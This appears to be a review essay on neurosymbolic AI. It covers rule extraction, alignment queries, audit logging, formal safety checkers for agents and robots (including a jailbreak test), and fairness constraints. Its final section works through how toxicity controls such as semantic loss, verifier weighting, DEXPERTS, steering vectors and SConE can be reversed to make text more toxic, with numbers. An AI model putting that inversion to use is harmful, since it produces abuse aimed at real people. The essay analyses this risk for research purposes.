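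To make a logical summary of a trained network, a researcher leaves the network unchanged and fits a short list of rules or a small decision tree to imitate its answers. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the summary and the network agree.

A list of rules can have high fidelity to a network and still leave many people without a correct explanation. Suppose a bank's network decides 10,000 applications and refuses 1,000, and the list matches 95% of its decisions, which leaves 500 where they differ. If all 500 are refusals, the list would have approved half of the refused applicants, so it can't explain those refusals. Even where the list matches the network's decision, its rules may not reflect how the network reached it.

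A longer summary can have higher fidelity, but it is harder to read. A decision tree ten levels deep, for example, can have 1,024 endings. Stan and colleagues also warn that a summary goes out of date when the network or its inputs change, so the developer has to extract it again.

Of the 273 studies in the review, 79 extracted summaries, 71 put rules into training, and 123 built systems that reason with symbols as they run. Extraction has stopped growing, with 37 studies from 2020 to 2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025, while studies of systems with built-in symbolic reasoning rose from 46 to 69. This shift makes sense for anyone who wants faithful explanations, because the derivation in such a system is part of the computation.

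### Querying a network and training the correction back in

Many explanation methods show that a network has learned something undesirable but offer no direct way to change it. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes repeatedly questioning the network and correcting it. The method uses Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that scores logical formulas by arithmetic on degrees of truth, as in the earlier example of "cat implies animal".

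Suppose a network sorts photographs of wolves and dogs, and an engineer suspects that it relies on snow. She collects photographs with and without snow and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that best separates the two sets. This direction, called a concept activation vector, lets a program score any photograph for snow. She can then ask how far the network's behaviour satisfies the formula

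for every photograph x, snow(x) implies wolf(x).

The program scores the formula for each photograph and combines the scores into one. If the combined score is high, the engineer can reject the pattern by adding a constraint, such as "a dog in the snow is not a wolf". Further training adjusts the network to satisfy the constraint better. She then queries it again and repeats the cycle until she is satisfied with the answers.

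She has to word the query carefully, because an implication counts as true whenever its first part is false. Suppose only 10 of 100 photographs show snow, and the network classifies none of those 10 as a wolf. The formula "if snow, then wolf" still holds for the other 90, so it scores 0.90. Restricting the query to the snowy photographs gives the correct score of zero. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* acknowledges that writing queries in logic is hard and suggests software to help, but argues that logic is more precise than ordinary language. Another risk is that the "snow" direction tracks something else, such as brightness.

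The cycle depends on the judgement of the person who accepts or rejects each pattern. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, also hope that symbols can give people and AI systems a common language. But they cite an analysis of 370 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. These losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. Approving or rejecting a network's rules is a decision task, so developers should test whether the reviewers improve the network.

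### What an audit would inspect

Guo and colleagues divide the audit of a neurosymbolic system into verification, traceability and correction. Verification means proving that a rule holds for every input. Traceability means reconstructing the steps that led to a decision, and correction means fixing an error without retraining the whole model. They rate five kinds of design:

| Design | Example | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
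|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network detects concepts, then a simple model or rules combine them | Concept bottleneck model | Low | High | High |
| Rules in the training loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Networks inside a logic program | DeepProbLog | Medium | High | Medium |
| Solver decides, network suggests steps | AlphaGeometry | High | High | Low |
| Language model with a knowledge graph | GreaseLM | Low | High | High |

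No design rates high on all three. Logic Tensor Networks rate low on correction because every new constraint requires more training. The query cycle also requires more training.

The ratings are judgements, and some look generous. A knowledge graph is a database of named things and the relations between them, and an auditor can see which entries a system retrieved. However, the survey notes that the language model may answer without using those entries, so the log doesn't show that the answer came from them. The survey also included only studies that proposed or evaluated a neurosymbolic design for one of the three purposes, so it is a good guide to what such designs might offer but not to how often they fail.

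A loan application shows the best an audit could achieve. Suppose a lender uses a neural network to read payslips and a conventional program to apply the 40% rule. The network reads an applicant's monthly income as $4,000, with 0.93 confidence, and her credit file lists debt payments of $1,800 a month. The program calculates a ratio of 45% and refuses the loan.

Stan and colleagues provide a checklist of what to record in such cases. Following it, the lender would store the time, a digital fingerprint of the payslip, the versions of the network and the rule, the comparison that triggered the refusal, any exceptions in force, and a standard reason code such as "debt payments too high for income". US credit regulations require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and this lender could take the reason from the log. Stan and colleagues also link these records to the transparency and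 record-keeping duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Those duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Suppose the applicant objects that she earns $4,800. The auditor opens the payslip and finds that the network missed a line for overtime. With the right income, the ratio is 37.5% and the loan qualifies under the rule. The log shows that the network misread the payslip, so the lender can correct the figure, rerun the decision and look for other payslips in the same format. If the network had read the payslip correctly, the applicant could have disputed the limit instead. The auditor can also rerun all the stored decisions to check that the lender applied its published rule.

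With a network that goes straight from payslip to decision, the auditor could rerun the decisions but couldn't tell a misread number from a bad policy. Recording the intermediate values lets the auditor tell them apart without understanding the network that produced those values, and this is the most convincing part of the case for auditing.

Most published work on credit falls well short of this example. According to Guo and colleagues, the field relies mainly on SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP can show that income mattered a great deal, but not that the applicant's debt ratio exceeded a limit. Two reviews they cite, covering 60 and 150 papers, found almost no work on causal explanations or on what would have changed the decision.

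In 2024, Lu and others described a logical neural network that predicts diabetes. It learns thresholds from data, and a doctor can compare them with clinical standards. Its accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 77.0% for a random forest, a conventional method. Readability didn't reduce accuracy here, but nearly one prediction in five was still wrong. Learned thresholds may be bad, so it is useful that a doctor can read and criticise them.

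Rules also need maintenance. Guo and colleagues warn that a knowledge graph can become outdated and then supply stale explanations with the same confidence as before. An audit should therefore check both whether the system followed the rules and when somebody last reviewed them.

### Checking answers and actions against formal rules

Current language models are too large for engineers to prove much about their parameters. Developers instead put a formal checker around the model. The checker can log every rule it applied, even though the model itself remains opaque.

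AgentSpec, which Wang and others introduced in 2025, checks the actions of AI agents, meaning models that act through other software. A developer writes each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to delete a file (the trigger) that is outside its working folder (the condition), the system asks the user first (the response). According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and eliminated hazardous actions by agents that control physical devices. It also kept autonomous vehicles' plans within the rules every time, and its checks added only milliseconds.

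RoboGuard, also from 2025, protects robots that take instructions through a language model. It first adapts general safety rules to the robot's surroundings, then uses temporal logic, a logic for statements about order and time, to produce a plan that obeys the rules. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to 2.5%.

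Other systems check what a model writes. Prenosil and others (2025) combined GPT-4 with a rule-based expert system to extract information from reports of PET/CT scans. In deciding which cases to include in a study, GPT-4 alone had an F1 score of 0.63, and the combination had a perfect 1.00. F1 falls with both missed cases and false ones. The rules also caught errors that the researchers had deliberately introduced into the anonymisation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and the rules might improve a current model much less.

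Another method, graph-constrained reasoning, restricts a language model to reasoning steps that follow existing paths in a knowledge graph. Its developers reported no invented paths, compared with 33% for an earlier method. The method guarantees that each link is in the graph, but not that the graph is right or that the path answers the question.

The teams that built the systems reported all these results, and Guo and colleagues collected them from the literature without repeating the tests. The results should carry less weight than independent measurements, which can be much less favorable. The survey also cites a 2024 assessment of legal research tools, in which Magesh and others found false or unsupported statements 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools retrieve documents and cite them, so the figures show that an answer can come with a source and still be wrong. But the figures don't test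 formal checking, because the tools don't check answers against formal rules.

One weak point of formal checking is the translation of ordinary language into logic. SELP, a planning system for robots, has a language model translate an instruction several times and keeps the formula that most of the translations agree on. It then blocks every step that would violate the formula. Its developers report that 98% of translations were correct. At that rate, ten translated rules would all be correct only about 82% of the time if errors were independent. Voting can't remove an error that most of the translations share, which may happen when the instruction is ambiguous.

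Guo and colleagues write that SELP never generates unsafe plans, but they report safety rates of 95.2% for drone navigation and 93.6% for moving objects on a table. The guarantee applies to the formula translated from the instruction, so if the translation is wrong, a plan can satisfy the formula and still violate the instruction. An auditor therefore needs to see the original instruction beside its translation, because a log with only the formula would show perfect compliance.

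Checking explanations is harder still. Farjami and others (2026) used several logics to verify explanations written in ordinary language. Verification with a modal logic, which can express obligation and permission, succeeded in 77.7% of cases and took 59 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for standard first-order logic. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a failure means that the explanation was bad or that the system mistranslated a good one.

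The problem grows when several agents work together. Developers can log every message and action, but Guo and colleagues describe identifying which agent caused an outcome as an unsolved problem. Rules that hold for each agent separately may also not hold for the group.

### How well researchers have tested the claim

Few researchers have tested on human subjects whether written rules help people understand a system. Stan and colleagues describe such studies as scarce. They also found that evaluation methods vary widely and that only a minority of papers link their explanations to policy or risk controls. Guo and colleagues add that benchmarks mostly score the final answer, so a system can do well even if its stated reasoning had little to do with that answer. Formal reasoning traces appear in only a small fraction of the literature they reviewed.

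Mättas and colleagues try to make such gaps visible by sorting 152 papers into 313 entries and labelling the evidence in each as measured, formally proved within a stated scope, merely claimed, or not evaluated. Labels like these matter for explainability because it is easy to print a rule and assume that somebody understood it.

Some of the favourable evidence is weaker than it appears. Guo and colleagues write that doctors' trust rose from about 67% to 94% when neurosymbolic explanations replaced purely neural ones. They say the finding "replicates across multiple healthcare studies" but cite only one. Higher trust is also a doubtful measure of success, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis would raise trust too.

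However, a larger experiment with 3,800 people found that those who could see how a model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, 2021, cited by Stan and colleagues). Too much information seems to have been part of the cause. The models in that experiment were not neurosymbolic, but a long list of rules could easily have the same effect. Stan and colleagues also cite work by Kliegr and others on twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people read rules, such as fixing on one striking number or favouring rules that confirm what they already believe.

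These findings weaken the case for explaining decisions to the public more than the case for auditing. An auditor has training, time and software that can rerun thousands of decisions, while a customer may have only a letter with a reason code. But an unfaithful trace can still mislead an auditor.

Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report faithfulness and compliance with the rules as well as accuracy. They want papers to state precisely which symbolic assumptions a system makes and how its training incorporated the rules. For high-stakes uses, they call for studies with users or test procedures designed around auditors. They also ask for benchmarks that pair each task with a machine-readable knowledge base, which would let different teams test their systems against the same rules and facts.

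## The case that written rules make a model fair

A readable rule can be grossly unfair, such as a lender's rule to refuse everyone from one district. The argument that written rules make a model fair therefore depends on rules that state the fairness standard itself. If engineers can write "men and women must have the same approval rate" as a formula, they can train a network on it, much as Ahmed and colleagues trained networks on the rules of Sudoku.

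### Three standards as formulas

Demographic parity requires a system to make favourable decisions at the same rate for every group. If Ŷ = 1 stands for a favourable decision and A for a protected attribute such as gender or race, the formula is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), for all groups a and b.

A bank meets this standard if it approves 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 500 women, which is 30% of each group. The formula compares only these rates, so the bank could choose the men by their finances and the women by lottery. In *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023) mention a related objection, that a system may approve unqualified people solely because they belong to a disadvantaged group.

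Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the usual formula, which Dwork and others proposed in 2012. In slightly simplified notation, it is

difference(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where f(x) is the score for person x and L is a fixed number. If L is 2, two applicants who are 0.05 apart can receive scores at most 0.10 apart. Somebody has to define the distance, which means deciding, for example, whether a two-year gap in employment makes two applicants different.

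Such a formula is easy to get wrong. Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the standard correctly in words but print the inequality with the two distances swapped. As printed, it would allow nearly identical applicants to receive opposite scores. A careful reader can catch the error because the rule is written down, but a network trained on it would learn the wrong standard.

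Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and others introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different:

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

X is everything else known about the person. The arrow means setting the attribute to a new value and adjusting everything that depends on it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman applying to law school. A program estimates the test score and grades she would have had as a man, and the school's prediction for that imaginary man must match its prediction for her.

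Changing only "female" to "male" on the form is a much weaker test. A network that isn't given the gender field always passes, even if it relies on other information that reveals gender.

### How Logic Tensor Networks train on a formula

Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced Logic Tensor Networks in 2016. With Samy Badreddine and Michael Spranger, they later set out the current version in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020). As in the query about wolves and snow, Logic Tensor Networks score a formula by its degree of truth, from 0 to 1. This approach is called fuzzy logic, and Heilmann and colleagues define its operators as follows:

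- u and v: u × v
- u implies v: 1 − u + u × v
- for all x: 1 − (average of (1 − u)^p)^(1/p), where u is the degree of truth for each x

Suppose a rule is fully true for nine people and fully false for one. With p = 1, "for all" is computed as the average, so the rule scores 0.90. The score falls to 0.68 with p = 2 and 0.37 with p = 5. A larger p therefore makes training concentrate on the people for whom the rule fails worst.

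Counterfactual fairness becomes the formula

for every person x and counterfactual version x′, D(x) ↔ D(x′),

where D is the network's prediction and the double arrow means that each side implies the other. Accuracy is also a formula: D(x) should be true for everyone whose correct answer is yes and false for everyone else. The program combines the scores for all the formulas into one level of satisfaction, and training minimises 1 minus that level.

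The fuzzy version can differ from the rule that people read, because its arithmetic gives higher scores to confident predictions as well as equal ones. Suppose the network gives an applicant and her male counterpart 0.5 each. Each implication is then 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the two together score 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. If another applicant gets 0.9 and her counterpart 0.6, the pair scores 0.64 × 0.94 = 0.60, which is higher even though the network treated the two differently.

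When the output is a continuous score, Heilmann and colleagues replace the double arrow with a measure of closeness that avoids this problem. They warn that the same satisfaction level could result from many tiny differences or from one person being treated very differently. Greco and colleagues found that the choice of fuzzy operators strongly affected how well their fairness rule worked. An outsider who wants to know what a network learned therefore needs to see how the closeness measure and operators are defined, as well as the formula.

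### What the experiments found

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, were the first to use Logic Tensor Networks for fairness. They first simulated loan applicants whose true quality as customers was unrelated to gender, but whose records under-reported errors for women. They sorted each gender into five bands by true quality, then added a rule for each band that men and women should get the same prediction. The gap between the genders fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. A real lender couldn't use this method directly because it doesn't know its applicants' true quality.

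They next used three standard datasets: Adult, for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year; German, for credit risk; and COMPAS, for predicting whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again within two years. Without a measure of true quality, they ranked people by the network's own scores and treated the top fifth of one group as equivalent to the top fifth of the other. This brings the groups' rates closer together, but it doesn't show that the people in matching fifths are alike.

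Before the rules were added, one group received positive predictions at no more than 0.4 times the rate of the other. A common industry standard requires at least 0.8. With the rules, the networks passed the thresholds on both of the paper's fairness measures. The paper also reports 7.1% higher accuracy on average than a rival fairness method, but it doesn't show how much the rules reduced accuracy compared with having none.

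Heilmann and colleagues provide that comparison for counterfactual fairness. They measured the average squared difference between the predictions for each person and for that person's counterfactual version, listed as the "gap" in the table below. A gap of 0.16 could mean that 16% of people would get the opposite answer and the rest the same one. The last column shows results for a network trained on the counterfactual versions as extra data, without a fairness rule.

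| Dataset and measure | No fairness rule | One rule for everyone | A rule for each subgroup | Extra data, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: gap | 0.160 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| Adult: accuracy | 78.2% | 75.8% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| COMPAS: gap | 0.156 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| COMPAS: accuracy | 67.1% | 67.5% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Law school: gap | 0.096 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Law school: prediction error | 0.767 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.771 |

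The rules reduced the gap by 59% to 99% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. That loss is more serious than it looks, because about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a program that answered "no" for everyone would be about as accurate as the network with one rule. Such a program would be perfectly counterfactually fair but useless. The network with subgroup rules doesn't have this problem, since it was more accurate than the network without any fairness rule.

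The last column suggests that most of the reduction in the gap came from the counterfactual data. Using the data without a rule achieved at least three quarters of the best reduction on every dataset, and on Adult it also gave higher accuracy than either kind of rule. The logical rules improved fairness further.

A single rule for everyone helped some people much more than others. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, white men gained the most. Women gained only slightly, and the gap grew for women in the "other" ethnic category. Separate rules for each combination of gender and race mostly prevented this.

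Adding more rules sometimes reduced one disparity but increased another. Heilmann and colleagues looked for unfavourable predictions that would have been reversed if the person had differed in a trait they can't reasonably change, such as age or marital status. When such a trait mattered more often for one group, they added a rule to make it irrelevant for that group. On the COMPAS dataset, a rule about age for black defendants reduced the imbalance in age but increased it for other attributes, especially the number of previous offences. In one run on the Adult dataset, three extra rules reduced the overall gap from 0.063 to 0.050, but the gap for the worst-affected subgroup rose from 0.073 to 0.139.

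All these gaps also depend on estimated counterfactuals. Nobody can observe the grades a woman would have had as a man, so Heilmann and colleagues estimated them with a generative model and an assumed causal diagram. They then tested the networks on estimates from the same model. A low gap therefore shows that a network treats people and their estimated counterparts alike, but those estimates may be wrong.

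Kestel and Kern tested whether the logic itself adds anything. They trained a network to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, then trained it further in two ways. One used a Logic Tensor Network formula for counterfactual fairness, and the other used a conventional penalty with the same aim. They created the counterfactual records by changing only the race field.

| Network | Accuracy | Difference in positive rates | Difference in error rates |
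|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1% | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Logical formula | 79.2% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Conventional penalty | 79.4% | 0.091 | 0.047 |

Both methods reduced unfairness without losing accuracy, and their results hardly differed. Kestel and Kern argue that the advantage of logic is convenience, because a user can add another rule in one line without working out a new statistical penalty.

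In *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2026), users instead write down how they think the data became biased. Suppose a company believes that its past managers rejected 30% of the qualified women who applied. If the network gives a woman a 0.8 probability of being qualified, the program predicts a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 probability that the old records show her as hired. Training compares the 0.56 with the records, and the company uses the 0.8 for its new decisions. Adriaensen and colleagues report that this works better than methods that assume a fixed type of bias or a fixed standard of fairness, on artificial data and on real tables and images. But the correction depends on the accuracy of the user's assumption. If the managers had really rejected 10% of qualified women, the program would overcorrect.

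The evidence so far comes mostly from small networks and tables of data. Heilmann and colleagues used a network with two layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and Greco and colleagues explicitly excluded large language models. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a written rule would make a chatbot fair.

### Whether fairness holds "by design"

Kestel and Kern state that Logic Tensor Networks cannot guarantee that their constraints are fully satisfied. A fairness rule in these networks is only a soft constraint, a term in the training loss, so nothing enforces it when the finished network scores somebody new. In the experiments, every network trained with a fairness rule still had a gap. This contradicts Popoola and Sheppard's survey, which describes the constraints as holding "by design".

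The rule can also fail when the population changes. Suppose a network approves everyone whose income is above a certain level, and 40% of each group earns more than that in the city that supplied the training data. If the lender then opens in a city where 40% of one group and 25% of the other earn more than that, approval rates there will be unequal even though the network hasn't changed.

The survey also wrongly credits Logic Tensor Networks to Riegel and others, who created a different system in *Logical Neural Networks* (2020). The mix-up matters because Riegel's system builds logical formulas into the structure of the network. Kestel and Kern describe it as guaranteeing that its constraints hold, but they know of nobody who has used it to reduce bias.

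Other methods can guarantee some kinds of fairness, but they limit the information a model can use or depend on assumptions that may be wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates a result by Kusner and others that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute does not influence. In the law school example, the assumed causal diagram shows gender influencing both test scores and grades, so the school could not use either directly. The guarantee also fails if the diagram is wrong. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) offers a proof for a neural network, but it holds only if the network has learned the distribution of counterfactuals well enough.

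No program can check for equal approval rates on a single application, because a rate describes many decisions. It can enforce equal rates on a batch, for instance by approving the top 30% of each group. This may require different cut-offs, such as a score of 620 for men and 600 for women. The program would then refuse a man with a score of 610 and approve a woman with the same score, which conflicts with treating similar people similarly.

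### Why the standards conflict

Other fairness standards compare a system's errors across groups. A court might use a program to flag defendants likely to be arrested again. Precision is the share of flagged people who are arrested again. The miss rate is the share of people arrested again whom the program did not flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of people not arrested again whom it flagged. Equal precision means a flag is equally reliable for each group. Equal false-positive rates mean that people who are not arrested again face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whichever group they belong to.

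Suppose the base rate, meaning the share of people arrested again, is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups. For 1,000 people in each, the numbers must be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 40 / 800 = 0.05 |

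A miss rate of 0.2 means that the program correctly flags 80% of those arrested again, which gives 400 and 160 people. With a precision of 0.8, there must be one wrongful flag for every four correct ones. In general, for a base rate b,

false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

If the program has the same precision and miss rate for both groups, its false-positive rates can be equal only if the groups' base rates are equal or it flags no one wrongly. Members of group A who are never arrested again are therefore four times as likely to be flagged as members of group B who are never arrested again.

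The court can't remove this difference without giving up something else. If it keeps the same precision and lowers the false-positive rate in group A to 0.05, the program can flag only 125 people there, 100 of them correctly, and the miss rate rises to 0.8. If it instead raises the false-positive rate in group B to 0.20 and keeps the miss rate at 0.2, the program flags 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly, so only half the flags in group B are correct. Demographic parity would require another change, because the program currently flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

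Kestel and Kern credit the proof of this kind of conflict to Chouldechova (2017). More data or better training can't remove the conflict as long as predictions are imperfect and base rates differ. We also can't tell from the figures which error matters most. A defendant wrongly held in jail and a victim of a crime that the court might have prevented could reasonably want different rules. The recorded base rates may also be unfair, since they count arrests, which depend on where the police patrol.

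Given all these requirements, a strict solver would report that no solution exists, but a Logic Tensor Network would produce a compromise without warning that the requirements conflict. The result would depend partly on the weight engineers gave each rule, so publishing the formulas without the weights would leave out part of how the decision was made.

Even a model that met all these standards could be unfair in its reasoning. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income, a difference that rules about outcomes would not detect.

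### Who chooses the rule

Proponents reply that a developer has to choose a standard anyway, and that a written rule makes the choice visible. Kestel and Kern point out that public agencies face competing goals and changing requirements, and replacing a system is expensive. With a common logical language, an agency could keep the same system, add or remove a rule, and compare the results before putting the change into use. In the court example, the agency could show the public three versions of the program and the number of people each would wrongly flag or miss.

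The same language can express aims that standard measures don't cover. *Extending Logic Tensor Networks to Implicit Feedback for Representation-Aware Music Recommendation* (Eckert, Lesota and Schedl, 2026) uses soft rules for fairness in music recommendation because conventional criteria are too rigid for nuanced social goals. Heilmann and colleagues also let people query the finished network, so someone with an unfavourable result can ask whether a similar person in the same subgroup got a different one. For a 23-year-old unmarried man, the query returned a married man of 24 in the same type of job.

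These are good reasons to prefer a written standard to a hidden one. However, a small group of experts may still write the rules, and few of the people affected can read first-order logic. Experts also make choices that the formula doesn't show. In their insurance experiment, Kestel and Kern grouped white and Asian people together as privileged because both had above-average rates of coverage, and put everyone else in the other group. A rule that makes these two groups equal could leave large differences within each. Heilmann and colleagues cite Simson and others, who found that developers often treat too few characteristics as sensitive.

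A fair process would have to let affected people question the choice of groups, distances and weights as well as the formula. They would need examples in plain language, such as how many applicants like them each version of the rule would refuse, and the power to have the rule changed. Neurosymbolic methods can make it easier to compare versions, but an organisation still has to decide whose objections count.

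## The case that the same control can produce harm

A control method takes a model and a target, which can be a logical formula or a verifier (a program or classifier that scores whether a finished text has a chosen property). The method makes outputs that meet the target more likely, whether or not the target is a good one. A company that wants polite replies and a harasser who wants abuse can therefore run the same program, and an improvement that helps the company will often help the harasser too.

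This argument is stronger than the familiar one that people can misuse any tool. Many safety devices, such as smoke detectors, can't be used to cause the harm they guard against. But developers of a detoxification method must first specify what counts as toxic, and anyone can use that specification to produce toxic output.

### The symmetry in the mathematics

In the earlier example, a network obeyed the rule "cat implies animal, and dog implies animal" with probability 0.82. Every output either obeys the rule or breaks it, so the network broke it with probability 0.18. In general,

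p(not α) = 1 − p(α),

and a program that has computed p(α) on a circuit needs only one subtraction to get the probability of the opposite rule.

The semantic loss for the opposite rule is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71. Training can reduce it by moving the same three probabilities in the opposite direction. For example, lowering the probability of "animal" from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the probability of a broken rule from 0.18 to 0.30. The loss is also steeper when the model is further from its target. At this starting point, the slope is 1/0.18 for the opposite rule and 1/0.82 for the original, so the gradient towards breaking the rule would be about 4.6 times as large as the gradient towards obeying it.

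In their 2023 detoxification experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used a formula that is true when a model's text contains any word from a list of profanities and slurs. They minimised the probability that this harmful formula is true, but maximising that probability is an equally well-defined mathematical problem.

Hard constraints reverse in the same way. The outputs that break the rule about cats and dogs have their own circuit:

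not animal AND [(cat AND (dog OR not dog)) OR (not cat AND dog)].

It gives 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.18, as it should. A sampler that works down this circuit, as Gen-C does, would always produce a cat or dog that isn't an animal, and the guarantee would be as firm as for the original rule.

A system with a verifier weights each text by the verifier's score. Suppose a model answers a complaint politely with probability 0.9 and rudely with probability 0.1, and a toxicity classifier scores the polite reply 0.05 and the rude one 0.95. To avoid toxicity, the system multiplies each reply's probability by one minus its score, which gives 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The rude reply then appears 0.6% of the time. To seek toxicity, the system multiplies by the scores themselves, which gives 0.045 and 0.095, and the rude reply appears 68% of the time. This is lower than the polite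 reply's 99.4% in the first case because the model's original probabilities favor the polite reply.

A third kind of control compares two auxiliary models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combine a base model with an "expert", trained on text that has the wanted property, and an "anti-expert", trained on text that has the unwanted one. The new probability of each token is proportional to

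P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^s,

where P comes from the base model, P⁺ from the expert and P⁻ from the anti-expert, and s sets the strength of control. Suppose the expert gives a word a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08. With s = 1, the method cuts the word's weight to a quarter. If the two models change places, it multiplies the weight by four. For detoxification, the anti-expert is a model that Liu and colleagues trained on toxic comments, so the protective system contains a toxic language model as one of its parts.

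### Warnings from the people who build the methods

In 2021, Liu and colleagues wrote that any controllable detoxification method "runs the risk of dual use", giving the example of automatically producing hateful text, including extremist text. In 2022, other researchers working on controllable generation warned of misinformation and of text that targets individuals to influence public opinion. The 2023 broader-impact statement applied the warning to a method based on logical constraints.

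More recent work extends this concern to activation steering, which adds a vector associated with some behaviour, such as toxicity, to a network's internal activations as it generates text. A positive multiple of the vector encourages the behaviour and a negative multiple discourages it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses such a vector to reduce toxicity and acknowledges that the mechanism "could in principle be inverted to amplify harmful behaviors". It says that all activation-steering methods share this problem, though anyone misusing them would need access to the model's internals.

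The number of such warnings adds little to the case, because they all rest on the same reasoning that the control can be reversed. For toxicity, most of these papers test only whether the control reduces it. However, two of the papers steered other properties in ways that are relevant to whether the same control can produce harm.

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2's text toward positive and negative sentiment. On neutral prompts, a classifier rated 50% of the unsteered continuations positive. Positive steering raised the share to 94%, and negative steering lowered it to 4%. Fluency fell by almost the same amount in both cases, with perplexity rising from 29.3 to 45.8 and 45.9.

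The two directions differed more on prompts that strongly suggested the opposite sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 alone continued positively almost every time, negative steering produced negative text in 64% of continuations. On prompts that it always continued negatively, positive steering produced positive text in only 36%. Human raters who compared pairs of texts showed the same asymmetry. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse. If toxicity behaved the same way, misuse would be easier than protection. But negative sentiment is different from toxicity, and they did not run the corresponding test for toxicity.

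In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, by contrast, Eshraghi and colleagues found in separate tests that reducing toxicity took less intervention than steering models towards fear and sadness. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering every token. For the emotions, they had to steer about 70% of the tokens to keep over 75% of the full effect. These are different behaviours, so the comparison can't settle whether toxicity is easier to reduce or increase. Which direction is easier depends on the property and on what the model already tends to write.

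### Steering one model in both directions

In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) measured control of toxicity in both directions, lowering it and raising it. Kareem Ahmed, who shares first authorship, was also first author of the 2023 paper on pseudo-semantic loss. The new method, SConE, uses a verifier because many properties don't depend on particular words. For example, "I'm sure you did your best" can be kind or contemptuous, and checking it against a word list can't distinguish the two.

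Before each token, SConE takes the candidates that the model considers most probable and drafts a continuation for each. It then estimates how likely texts similar to that draft are to have the target property. The similar texts come from the same kind of local distribution as in the pseudo-semantic loss. Scoring all of them is impossible, so the program scores the draft and extrapolates:

average of φ(y) ≈ φ(d) + ∇φ(d) · (average of e(y) − e(d)).

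Here φ is the verifier's score, d is the draft, y ranges over the similar texts, and e is the average of a text's word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the verifier. The gradient ∇φ(d) measures how quickly the score changes as those numbers change. SConE multiplies each candidate's probability by its estimate, rescales the results and draws the next token.

To steer away from toxicity, the program replaces φ with 1 − φ. For any given draft, the new estimate is exactly one minus the old one, because the formula is linear in φ. The approximation is therefore equally accurate in both directions, and switching direction takes no extra computation.

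Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They took 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and had the model generate ten continuations of at most 25 tokens for each prompt. They compared SConE with best-of-n, which generates several texts and keeps the one with the best score.

| Aim and method | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
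|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.25% | 10.00% | 64.50% | 12.18 |
| Less toxic, best-of-n | 2.75% | 1.00% | 4.50% | 15.46 |
| Less toxic, SConE | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 14.88 |
| More toxic, best-of-n | 62.50% | 37.00% | 88.00% | 13.97 |
| More toxic, SConE | 93.75% | 88.00% | 99.50% | 23.87 |

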